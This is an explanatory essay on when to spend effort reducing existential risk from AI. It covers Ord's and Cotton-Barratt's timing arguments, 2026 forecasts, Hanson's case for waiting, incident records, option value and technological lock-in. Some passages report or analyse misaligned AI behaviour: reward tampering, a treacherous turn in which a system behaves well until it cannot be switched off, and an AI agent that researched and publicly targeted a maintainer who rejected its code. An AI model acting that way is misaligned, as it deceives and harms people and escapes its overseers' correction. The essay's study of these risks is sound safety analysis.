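# When to work on reducing existential risk from a developing technology

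## What the question is and what depends on it

Some technologies may one day be able to cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People who want to prevent that have limited time and money, which they can spend decades before the technology becomes dangerous, shortly before, or afterward. An hour of work can be worth far more at one of these times than at another. The example in most of the literature is artificial intelligence (AI), but the reasoning applies to any technology whose worst dangers are still in the future.

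A researcher deciding what to do this year can study the risk herself, train other people who will study it later, or take a well-paid job, save, and fund research in ten years. If the technology becomes dangerous in eight years, her savings will arrive two years too late and her students will have had little time to contribute. If it takes forty years, her students will have trained students of their own and her savings will have grown, but her early papers may be about designs that engineers dropped long before. She has to choose without knowing when the technology will become dangerous.

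The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), describes an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's whole future. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential also counts, even if people survive. A war that kills millions does not count if civilisation recovers.

Direct work is work on the risk itself, such as technical safety research or drafting a rule. Capacity building increases the amount or quality of later work through training, recruitment, fundraising or new institutions. The two can overlap, since a good safety paper can also draw students into the field. The arrival date is when the technology becomes able to cause the catastrophe.

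Marginal value is the expected benefit of one extra unit of work, given all the other work that people will do. Work on a problem has diminishing returns because the first researchers take the most promising ideas, so even a vital problem may gain little from one more researcher if thousands already work on it. The other work includes work in future years, so the marginal value of an hour today depends on how many years remain.

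### Three questions about time

People often conflate three questions about timing: when to do the work, which arrival date to prepare for, and when to launch the technology.

A person can start work today on a danger she expects in fifty years, so choosing when to work is separate from choosing whether to prepare for early or late dangers. Early dangers can also require different work from later ones. In the case of climate change, the EA Forum's short overview *Timing of existential risk mitigation* says that any very large effects within the next decade would probably come from unforeseen feedbacks rather than from the gradual warming caused by industrial emissions. Someone who worries about the next decade therefore has reason to look for such feedbacks, while someone who worries about the next century has more reason to cut emissions.

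The decision to launch a technology rests mostly with its developers and with governments. Asteroids, which the same overview treats as a risk spread roughly evenly over time, involve no such decision. The decision matters a great deal for AI, because a company that holds a system back also delays its arrival. A forecast of the arrival date is therefore partly a forecast of what companies and governments will choose to do, and a safety researcher who treats the date as independent of those choices will misread the forecast.

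### The two founding texts

Two short pieces from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, set out most of the considerations that later writers use. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay dated 3 July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for capacity building and changes of direction over the following decade, with more of the direct work in the decades after that. He closed by asking whether he had missed a major effect and whether quantitative models would help. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt identified a missing effect and built models of it in a 2015 technical report, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. In a note added to the copy of the essay on the institute's site, Ord credits Cotton-Barratt with "a major additional reason" for early direct work.

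Ord's five considerations are these:

- Nearsightedness: people know less about a risk, and about what would reduce it, the further off it is.
- Course setting: a change of direction in a long effort is worth more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement: skills, influence and sound organisation pay off in every year that remains.
- Growth: early money and early recruits bring in more of both.
- Serial depth: some research consists of steps that must follow one another, so extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

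Of the five reasons, only nearsightedness favours waiting. Course setting, self-improvement and growth favour starting early, but mainly on things other than direct work. Only serial depth is mainly a reason for early direct work, and Ord said he was less certain of it than of the others. His conclusion follows almost immediately from these reasons, so another strong reason for early direct work can change it.

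He thought the stakes were large. He found it "quite plausible" that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much now as later. He gave no calculation for either figure, so both are best read as rough orders of magnitude. He also allowed for some early direct work to find out whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, or give a young movement something concrete to raise money for. In each case, though, he valued the research for how it would help later work.

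The choice facing the researcher with three options may also depend on talent. A commenter on the forum copy wrote that someone with a great talent for AI research should probably do AI research, and someone with a great talent for recruitment should recruit. This is compatible with Ord's argument, which concerns how a whole community should spread its labour over the decades and does not settle what each member should do in a given year.

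Cotton-Barratt accepted that Ord's considerations mostly favour capacity building in the near term, but gave two reasons for doing more direct work early. First, long-term plans may come to nothing, because a catastrophe may happen first or unforeseen events may ruin the preparations. Second, if the technology arrives soon, only people working today can reduce the risk, whereas many others will have the chance to work on it if it arrives late. Because the work has diminishing returns, an extra hour does more good if the technology arrives soon, since fewer hours will be worked in total.

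Cotton-Barratt divided the future of AI into soon scenarios, in which it arrives within 20 years, and later scenarios, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. He tentatively concluded that the field might be putting too little into the soon scenarios, even though they were less likely. He and Ord disagree less than the labels "direct work early" and "capacity first" suggest. Both held that work aimed at later scenarios was useful mainly for attracting more attention and more work. They differ on how much weight to give to the chance that the later scenarios are the wrong ones to plan for.

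### How far the dates have moved

Both texts assumed a long wait. Ord used his institute's survey of 174 experts, in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. For a subgroup drawn from the "Top 100" AI researchers, it was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A year later, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come after about 2035 than before.

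Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, and they concern different milestones. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The project released its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in April and its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded with his own odds in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone score the AGI 2027 forecast?"), compares the project's April forecast with two others about artificial general intelligence (AGI). One comes from a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the other from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*.

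| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone and its definition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey that Ord used | 2014 or shortly before | Roughly human-level AI | Median 2040 (2050 in the "Top 100" subgroup) |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Mid-2028, the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project |
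| Forecasting Research Institute panel, from Lee | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AGI: better than top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| *State of AI Report*, from Lee | 8 October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
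| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | In 2027: under 50%, but not far under |

Definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. A system that can take over AI research need not be able to do nearly all other office work at a tolerable price. But apart from the limit on cost, Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a harder target than the AGI of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the AI Futures Project still puts a substantial chance on it before 2028. On that comparison, the two groups' forecasts differ by two decades because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

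The recent change is also sudden. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Three months later, both thought 2027 likely.

The largest cause was a 5 November report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Before the report, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their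 model.

Outsiders cannot check most of the data behind METR's estimate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most worried, has asked for much more and better evidence. Mother Jones found that even among people who fear AI takeover, most think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

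There is also evidence on the other side. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that from June to October OpenAI's internal figure for tasks completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario projected. His critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. Both sets of evidence can therefore be accurate, and neither is enough to establish what is happening across the industry.

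The longer forecasts have their own weakness, a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes superforecasters and gave its answers half a year before METR's report, which are reasons to doubt that its median would still be 2050 today. This record is weaker evidence about the 2040s, since a panel can misjudge the next 18 months and still be right that the last stretch will take decades.

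Safety work has to be finished before human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and none of these milestones marks that point. Mowshowitz distinguishes it from other dates that people call "timelines", such as when AI gains a given capability or when a takeover becomes visible. That point could come soon after AI takes over AI research or a good deal later. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though its forecasters are calling for a pause.

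For the researcher who would save for ten years, the decision depends almost entirely on which forecast is right. Her fund would open in late 2036, some nine years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research and fourteen years before the panel's median for AGI. Only the latest forecasts now leave about as much time as Ord's 25 to 35 years, since 2050 is 24 years away. His case for putting capacity first weakens as that interval shrinks, because students and institutions need years before they produce anything. This does not mean she should plan only for 2027. Mowshowitz thinks it is a clear mistake to dismiss the chance of superintelligence in 2027. He is equally critical of plans that need time beyond that year and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

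## Waiting until the danger is better understood

Ord's 2014 essay gives only one reason for putting off direct work, which is nearsightedness. Its example is someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterward that AI was not the most important danger, or that she had worked on a minor part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work without her, and rules on AI research might have mattered more than the research. Ord does not blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she relied on luck when she could have waited until she knew more.

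Not knowing enough now is a reason to wait only if people will know more later. A catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects can happen only once, so people will never be able to rank the risks from a record of past cases. But they do learn more about a technology as engineers settle on designs. A safety researcher in 2014 could hardly have known that the leading AI systems of 2026 would develop from programs that predict text, and work tied to a different design may be of little use now.

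Companies fix the faults that their customers notice, so whether somebody else would have done the work depends largely on who profits from it. If a company would have fixed a fault in three years, a researcher who fixes it today gains three years. Those years matter much more when the danger is close than when it is decades away.

Ord guessed that early research has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. To see how the difference could be that large, suppose an early project has a 50% chance each of addressing the right risk, addressing the right part of it, and being something nobody else would have done. If these chances are independent, one early project in eight is useful. If better tools will also double a researcher's speed, an hour of early work is worth a sixteenth of a later hour by someone who has those tools and knows which projects are useful.

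Nobody will know all the answers later, though. If each chance rises only to 80%, about half of the later projects are useful, and an early hour is worth about an eighth of a later one. It is worth less than a tenth only if researchers know very little now and will know much more later. That is plausible for a danger 30 years away, but much less so for one five years away, because the later researcher will have learned little more than the early one.

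### Hanson's case for waiting

Ord recommended capacity building first, but the economist Robin Hanson thought it was too soon for most of that as well. He gave two reasons for waiting in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. People will know more later, and resources they save now will have grown. These reasons apply to almost any distant problem, so anyone who wants to act early has to show that the problem is an exception.

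Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had nothing to work on, and founding a field to study nuclear war would have been absurd. He accepted that fields take time to build, but thought people should start only when the time left is roughly how long it takes to build one.

The comparison depends on how far away human-level AI is. Hanson thought it was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Even the most distant of the 2026 forecasts in the previous section has a median of 2050, 31 years after he spoke. A new field can easily need much of that time to train people and develop methods.

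Hanson's most important claim is that people will notice problems in time. Most failures are frequent and small, like car crashes, so people can study real ones before they face large ones. Even to anticipate failures that never happen, engineers need a design to work from. They can't ask what follows if a particular pipe in a nuclear plant bursts until someone has drawn the plant. Hanson thought 100 people were probably enough for general thinking about what might go wrong with AI, and that even ten might do. He thought some of them should keep asking whether it was time for more work, perhaps with the help of a system that tracks progress.

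Hanson also thought that early warnings could do harm. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that it is time to colonise space, and the public has learned to ignore them. He feared that by the time the danger from AI was acute, people would have learned to ignore warnings about it too.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability that improve gradually. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stops sending cars to the right places, the firm will notice and replace it. Competition and liability insurance limit the damage from worse failures, much as they do when human managers escape their owners' control. Money invested today will grow, so it will pay for far more analysis once people can see how real systems fail.

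Hanson made an exception for what he called lumpy progress, which comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. If an AI system could go from weak to unstoppable in a single jump on an unpredictable date, people would have to prepare immediately. Even if the average wait were two centuries, the chance of a jump next year would be about 0.5%, which he considered high enough to act on. He thought such jumps unlikely because most innovation consists of small improvements, and because experienced AI researchers did not think one was close. He would reconsider if there were evidence that a better architecture can make a system 10 or 100 times better, not just 10% better.

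Two parts of Hanson's case for waiting have weakened since he made it. Money that earns 3% a year above inflation doubles in about 23 years but grows by only about a quarter in eight, so saving achieves little if the early forecasts are right. The concrete systems he wanted to wait for also now exist. Even in 2019 he approved of work on problems people already faced, such as automated hacking and faked videos, and by that standard much safety work on today's AI is timely. He can still object to work on dangers that no existing system displays, and that objection holds if those dangers will first appear in a mild form, with enough time left to respond.

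### Why a warning might come too late

In 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander addressed a similar objection in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. His readers had compared early AI safety work to Alan Turing trying to stop computer hacking in 1945. Turing might have advised people to lock their punch cards away from German spies. Alexander took the comparison seriously and thought there was only about a 50% chance that useful research was already possible.

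Alexander replied that some problems affect broad classes of minds, whatever the details of their design. One is wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards finds a way to trigger the reward directly and neglects its task. Another affects any system that decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, because anyone can control it by promising an enormous reward that it cannot quite rule out. Alexander wanted people to understand such problems before engineers had to solve them, though he did not expect anyone in 2015 to write the code for a future AI's conscience.

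He gave three reasons for not leaving this to later researchers:

- A system may behave well only while it is too weak to do otherwise. If people can switch it off, its best way to cure cancer is to find medicines that people want. Once they cannot, it may have better ways that people would hate. Bostrom calls this change a treacherous turn, and tests on weaker systems would not reveal it.
- AI may pass from human level to far above it in days or months, which would leave no time to test the first human-level systems.
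- Hard problems can simply take a long time. The organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College gave themselves two months to teach computers human language.

The treacherous turn is the most direct challenge to Hanson, because small failures might never reveal the large one. But Alexander's own evidence is mixed. He wrote that an AI with a dog's intelligence would not learn to tamper with its own reward, but the same essay describes a simple evolutionary program that did much the same thing by setting its own score to an absurdly high number. So at least one of his three problems appeared in a weak system first, as Hanson would expect. A system that hides its aims until it is strong is a different case, because its early good behaviour would be misleading.

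Even a visible warning might not make people act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He meant a signal so clear that everyone knows the danger is near, and knows that everyone else knows it. He drew on an experiment published in 1968, which Katja Grace describes in her 2021 reply. John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that people who hear about AI risk behave like the students who had company, hiding any worry to avoid looking foolish.

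He also doubted that experts can tell when a technology is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and in 1903 they flew. If an inventor can misjudge his own work by that much, people who wait for experts to agree that it is time to start are likely to start late.

Grace agrees that embarrassment holds people back but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people in groups stayed seated while a real alarm rang. She thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people risk ridicule by speaking first. She expects this process to be slower than it should be, but not to stop.

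Her account is the more believable of the two, but it still leaves a problem for Hanson, who needs a warning to arrive and people to act on it quickly. If public concern always trails the evidence, anyone who plans to wait should say in advance what sign will end the wait. Hanson's tracking system could supply that sign if people agreed beforehand on what it should measure and what they would do at each reading.

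### What the AI incidents of 2026 add

Researchers now have many small failures to study. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025. That fits Hanson's expectation that AI would go wrong on a small scale first. But the count's compilers attributed 211 of the incidents (57%) to malicious actors. Those cases show what people do with AI and are poor evidence about whether an AI system would turn against its users.

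*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests rules for an international response on ten incidents. In one, a software maintainer rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent then researched him and targeted him in public. Under the rules, this incident leads only to an alert. Psychological harm to chatbot users leads to escalation, after OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. Ranking the incidents this way is reasonable given the amount of harm, but the agent incident is more informative for someone watching for the first signs that AI systems are escaping control.

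Near misses are the most useful warnings when the first full accident could leave no chance to learn from it, but some records leave them out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. When it draws on a database of news events, it keeps only those in which harm occurred, which suits a study of actual harm but excludes near misses.

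Spending plans face the same difficulty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments with limited resources could concentrate on types of incident that are spreading fast, and that passive horizon scanning may be enough for types that have never occurred. This is a sensible rule for fraud or faked videos, where early cases do limited damage. But for existential risk, it would keep spending low until the catastrophe had happened.

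A period with few incidents doesn't prove much either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that if people restricted the development of advanced AI and few incidents followed, this would be only weak evidence that they could safely lift the restrictions, because the systems they built next might behave differently from those they had observed.

METR's November report on Anthropic also looks more like the accumulating evidence Grace describes than like a fire alarm, since some forecasters changed their forecasts much more than others in response. Warnings are therefore arriving, but people have not agreed on what they mean. A plan to wait for agreement could fail even if Hanson is right that problems appear in small forms first.

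### What waiting is worth

In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land. A society that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but it cannot get the valley back once it builds the dam. If better information is expected, the reversible choice is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits would suggest.

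Suppose a safety team has two possible research directions, exactly one of which will work, and enough money to pursue one. If it picks now, it has a 50% chance of success. If it waits, it will learn which direction is right, but there is a 20% chance that it will then be too late. Waiting therefore has an 80% chance of success, and it is the better choice as long as the chance of being too late is below 50%. If the team already has good evidence that gives it a 70% chance of picking correctly, waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below 30%.

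The case for waiting depends heavily on the assumption that picking now uses up the only budget. If the team can pick now and still afford to switch later, it succeeds with its first choice half the time and has an 80% chance of recovering in the other half, for a total of 90%. Waiting then loses its advantage because the early choice no longer rules anything out. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports keeping options open, which sometimes means starting now. Some options also disappear while people wait, which is a separate reason to hurry.

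Waiting also assumes that the danger will become better understood even if nobody researches it. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that people learn things from concrete research that they can't learn from abstract theorising, and compared it to software development, where programmers try something and see how it works before deciding what to do next. If nobody does the research, the team that waits may know no more at the end than at the start. It must then guess with less time left, and succeeds only 40% of the time.

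| What the team does | Added assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Picks now and spends everything | None | 50% |
| Waits, then spends everything | The right answer arrives without research | 80% |
| Picks now and switches if wrong | It can afford a second full attempt | 90% |
| Waits, then guesses | Nothing arrives without research | 40% |
| Spends a tenth on a pilot study, then the rest | The pilot gives the answer, and success falls in proportion to the money spent | 72% |

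The chance of being too late is 20% in every row that involves a later attempt. Waiting beats an immediate guess if the answer has more than a 25% chance of turning up without research. For AI it often will, because companies build new systems whether or not safety researchers study them, and researchers can learn from those systems which designs matter. Companies have less reason to find out whether a given safety method works, so that knowledge is less likely to turn up without research. The pilot study is a good compromise when the information has to come from research, and Ord himself allowed for early work of this kind.

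### Historical cases of early action

If early work usually fails for lack of knowledge, history should contain many failures and few successes. For *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), AI Impacts looked for efforts that resembled early AI safety work. The danger had to be new, the prediction had to be complicated, and leading scientists had to be largely unconcerned. The response had to be useful for little besides addressing that danger, get almost no feedback, and begin at least 15 years before people expected the event. AI Impacts wanted to know whether successes of this kind are rare because such efforts fail or because few people make them.

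The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission and 11 years before the first atomic bomb. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Most other scientists took no interest in his concern about the danger for at least five years.

In a 2015 project for MIRI, Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions and warns that nobody had separately checked them. Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but his patent neither kept the technology secret nor attracted the military's attention. His later campaign to stop physicists publishing sensitive results was more successful. It largely ended when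 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper that then led several powers to start nuclear programmes.

Secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that project fell far behind the American one for other reasons as well. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up an advisory committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. So Szilárd saw the danger early but had little clear effect on it. His secrecy campaign made most of its progress after the discovery of fission in late 1938, when other physicists could see why he was worried. This is some evidence for Hanson's view.

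H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* is a purer example of nearsightedness. It described atomic weapons, but the bombs were small and burned indefinitely, leaving battlefields uninhabitable. Although Wells was right about the general danger, a government that prepared for the bombs he described would have prepared for the wrong ones.

Biologists acted early, though not decades early, and got better results. When they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a group of them asked the national academies to study the danger, although "no hazard has yet been" established (letter reproduced in NIH 2022). In July 1974 a committee called for a halt to a large category of experiments, and researchers complied (Center for Genetics and Society). About 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They graded experiments by risk, kept the most dangerous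 off-limits and allowed others under suitable containment.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) compared that meeting with preparations for AI. The meeting is good evidence that scientists can act before anyone is hurt. But the biologists knew which experiments were in question and could perform them immediately, so they did not have to guess about a technology decades away.

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa scored 20 more leads, mainly on how early people acted and how little feedback they had. None scored above Szilárd's 7.2 out of 10, and Asilomar scored 5.7. Six seemed promising enough to study further. One was Alexander Fleming's warning, in his 1945 Nobel lecture, that people who took too little penicillin could make microbes resistant to it. Korzekwa did not know how much effect the warning had.

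Korzekwa found that feedback was more common than he had expected. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and Swiss planners who fortified the Alps could watch other countries' wars. He concluded that AI safety researchers may also turn out to have plenty of feedback, or that AI may be unusual in offering so little. The growing record of AI incidents supports the first possibility for everyday failures, but it cannot settle which is right for a system that behaves well until it is powerful.

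These cases cannot show how often early action succeeds. Korzekwa found his leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. He spent about half an hour on each lead, and his margins of error were so wide that more than half the cases might have outscored Szilárd. People were already citing Grace's two subjects as successes when she chose them. Carl Shulman, who had compiled a similar list, noted in a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI?* that many such cases are known because the people involved were prescient or had an impact. People who prepared for a danger that never came, or who failed without leaving a record, are likely to be missing.

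The history of one technology is also a weak guide to another. Ord (2022), in a study of the atomic bomb, says that the bomb's development might have gone differently if it had happened again. He recommends reading this history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, for hints about dangers and strategies, rather than as a map.

### How early AI safety research has held up

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead only as far as present knowledge of AI and society allows. Some early AI safety research stayed within that limit and some deliberately went beyond it, so the field now has cases against which to test his view.

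The best-known success of early AI safety research is a method for learning from human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the first was then trained to behave in ways the second predicted people would prefer. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022. Within about five years, work that began as safety research on simulated robots and video games had become a standard part of building AI systems.

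This is evidence against waiting until a dangerous system exists. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's view, since the researchers had working programs to experiment on and could quickly see whether the method worked. The method also made AI products more useful, so a company might well have developed it a few years later anyway. How much it reduces existential risk is uncertain, because a system trained on people's approval can learn to give answers that only look good to them.

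Research on agent foundations went well beyond what anyone could test. Researchers in this area, many of them at MIRI, study how an ideal reasoner should make decisions or reason about itself, without assuming a particular design. An online forum for the work opened in 2014, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. In his essay, Alexander argues for such research by comparing it to relativity. Physicists worked it out long before anyone could build a spaceship fast enough to need it, so if the need ever becomes urgent, nobody will have to spend the first years on basic theory.

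Alexander also wrote that he would be astonished if future AI used neither reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, nor formal mathematical decision-making. He was right about reinforcement learning, which companies now use widely. But the leading systems are trained neural networks that do not choose their actions by working through an explicit decision theory, so the results of agent foundations do not apply to them directly. Hanson granted in the 2019 interview that people worried about AI had pushed decision theory in new directions when it was somewhat stuck. He thought this might justify the work as scholarship, regardless of its use for AI.

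Supporters of agent foundations can reply that the theory concerns systems far more capable than today's, so its absence from current practice is weak evidence against it. This is fair if such systems are decades away, but if they arrive in the next few years, engineers will have very little time to turn the theory into something they can use, and most of the benefit of starting early will be lost.

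## Early decisions that become hard to reverse

Waiting for better knowledge has a drawback if important decisions become harder to change in the meantime. Even if they don't become harder to change, correcting course later means that less of the total work goes in the better direction, which is why Ord wanted course setting done early.

In the version of his essay that the Global Priorities Project published, Ord imagines a community that is training many specialists to fight one risk when it should be building more general skills. Each year the community delays changing course, more people commit to the wrong specialism. He counted the essay as course setting because he hoped it would redirect the community's work.

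Suppose a safety effort will last 30 years, does the same amount of work every year and is heading in a useless direction. Changing direction after 5 years redirects 83% of the total work, and changing after 15 years redirects 50%. But someone who acts early knows less about which direction is right. Suppose they would choose correctly 60% of the time after 5 years and 90% of the time after 15, and that a wrong choice is as useless as the original direction. On average, the early change then makes 50% of the total work useful, and the late one 45%.

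Waiting becomes the better choice if the effort is growing. If the amount of work doubles every five years, about half of it is done in the last five. A correction after 15 years still redirects 89% of the total, so on average 80% of the work is useful, compared with 59% for the early correction. Choosing a direction late therefore wastes a smaller share of the work in a field that is expected to grow fast.

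This changes if early members of the field determine what later ones do. If the first researchers train everyone who follows, a mistake made in year two can still affect the work in year twenty. Ord's specialists are an example. The calculation also includes only one correction, and the chance of a second would favour acting early.

In Ord's example, course setting redirects the safety effort, but it can also redirect the technology, for instance by persuading engineers to choose a design that outsiders can inspect. Redirecting the technology can be worth more, because a safer design reduces the risk even if safety researchers later achieve little. It is also harder, because safety researchers can change their own direction by convincing one another and their funders, while companies with customers, investors and competitors control the technology's design. A design may also become standard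 while researchers are still deciding whether it is dangerous.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only after people have built it, used it widely and organised other activities around it.

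Nearsightedness is thus a reason to wait, but waiting makes change harder. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. He also advised keeping several technical options open and preferring those with a low control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy once a mistake is found. If people cannot estimate that cost, they should choose an option with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they have to abandon it.

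Collingridge looked for inflexibility in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Large units can make production cheaper, but they also make mistakes slower and more expensive to undo. Mistakes can also be hard to notice. If electricity planners build for generous forecasts of demand, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and the forecasts then look correct.

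Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to decide whom a technology affects, or how those people could gain influence over it. His remedy has a more serious limit for existential risk, because it works only if people survive their mistakes. He thought people should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. That would rule out building a system that might escape control the first time anyone runs it. His advice is easier to apply to earlier decisions, such as which design to develop and how much of the economy to make dependent on it.

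### How one reactor design became dominant

The dilemma matters only if a technology is harder to change later. *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, examines a case where this was true. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, but engineers in the 1950s also had serious alternatives, including gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors.

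Cowan argued that light water reactors came to dominate nuclear power largely because of their head start. The US Navy chose the design for submarines and paid for much of its development. When a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, engineers already knew this design best. Government support and manufacturers' willingness to sell early plants at a loss helped it spread. By the time the alternatives were ready to compete, light water had an advantage in experience that they could not easily overcome.

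In a simplified example of this kind of lock-in, reactor costs fall by 10% with every doubling of the number built. The first reactor of design A costs $100 million, and the first of design B costs $90 million. Buyers have already built eight of A, and the eighth cost about $73 million. The eighth of B would cost only about $66 million, but someone would have to pay $90 million for the first. A buyer who wants a single reactor will therefore choose A, even though buyers as a group would eventually save money by switching. B would have been cheaper from the first reactor onward if they had chosen it at the start.

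Cowan reported that many experts considered light water inferior, but the alternatives never received as much investment, so nobody knows how well they would have performed. Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept building heavy-water reactors and Britain kept building gas-cooled ones for decades. One case also can't show how common the problem is. In another 1990 paper, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the most famous example, the standard typewriter keyboard, and found little good evidence that its main rival was better.

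The Navy was choosing an engine for submarines, where a compact reactor is especially valuable. Anyone who wanted a different design for power stations would have had to realise, years before there was a market for nuclear power stations, that the Navy's choice would matter.

### The cost of late change in software

Software engineers have much more data on late corrections. In 1976 Barry Boehm reported that the cost of fixing an error rises steeply the longer it stays in a project. His 1981 book used data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In its best-known chart, the cost for large projects rises about 100-fold before the software reaches the customer. A steep rise is plausible because one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code.

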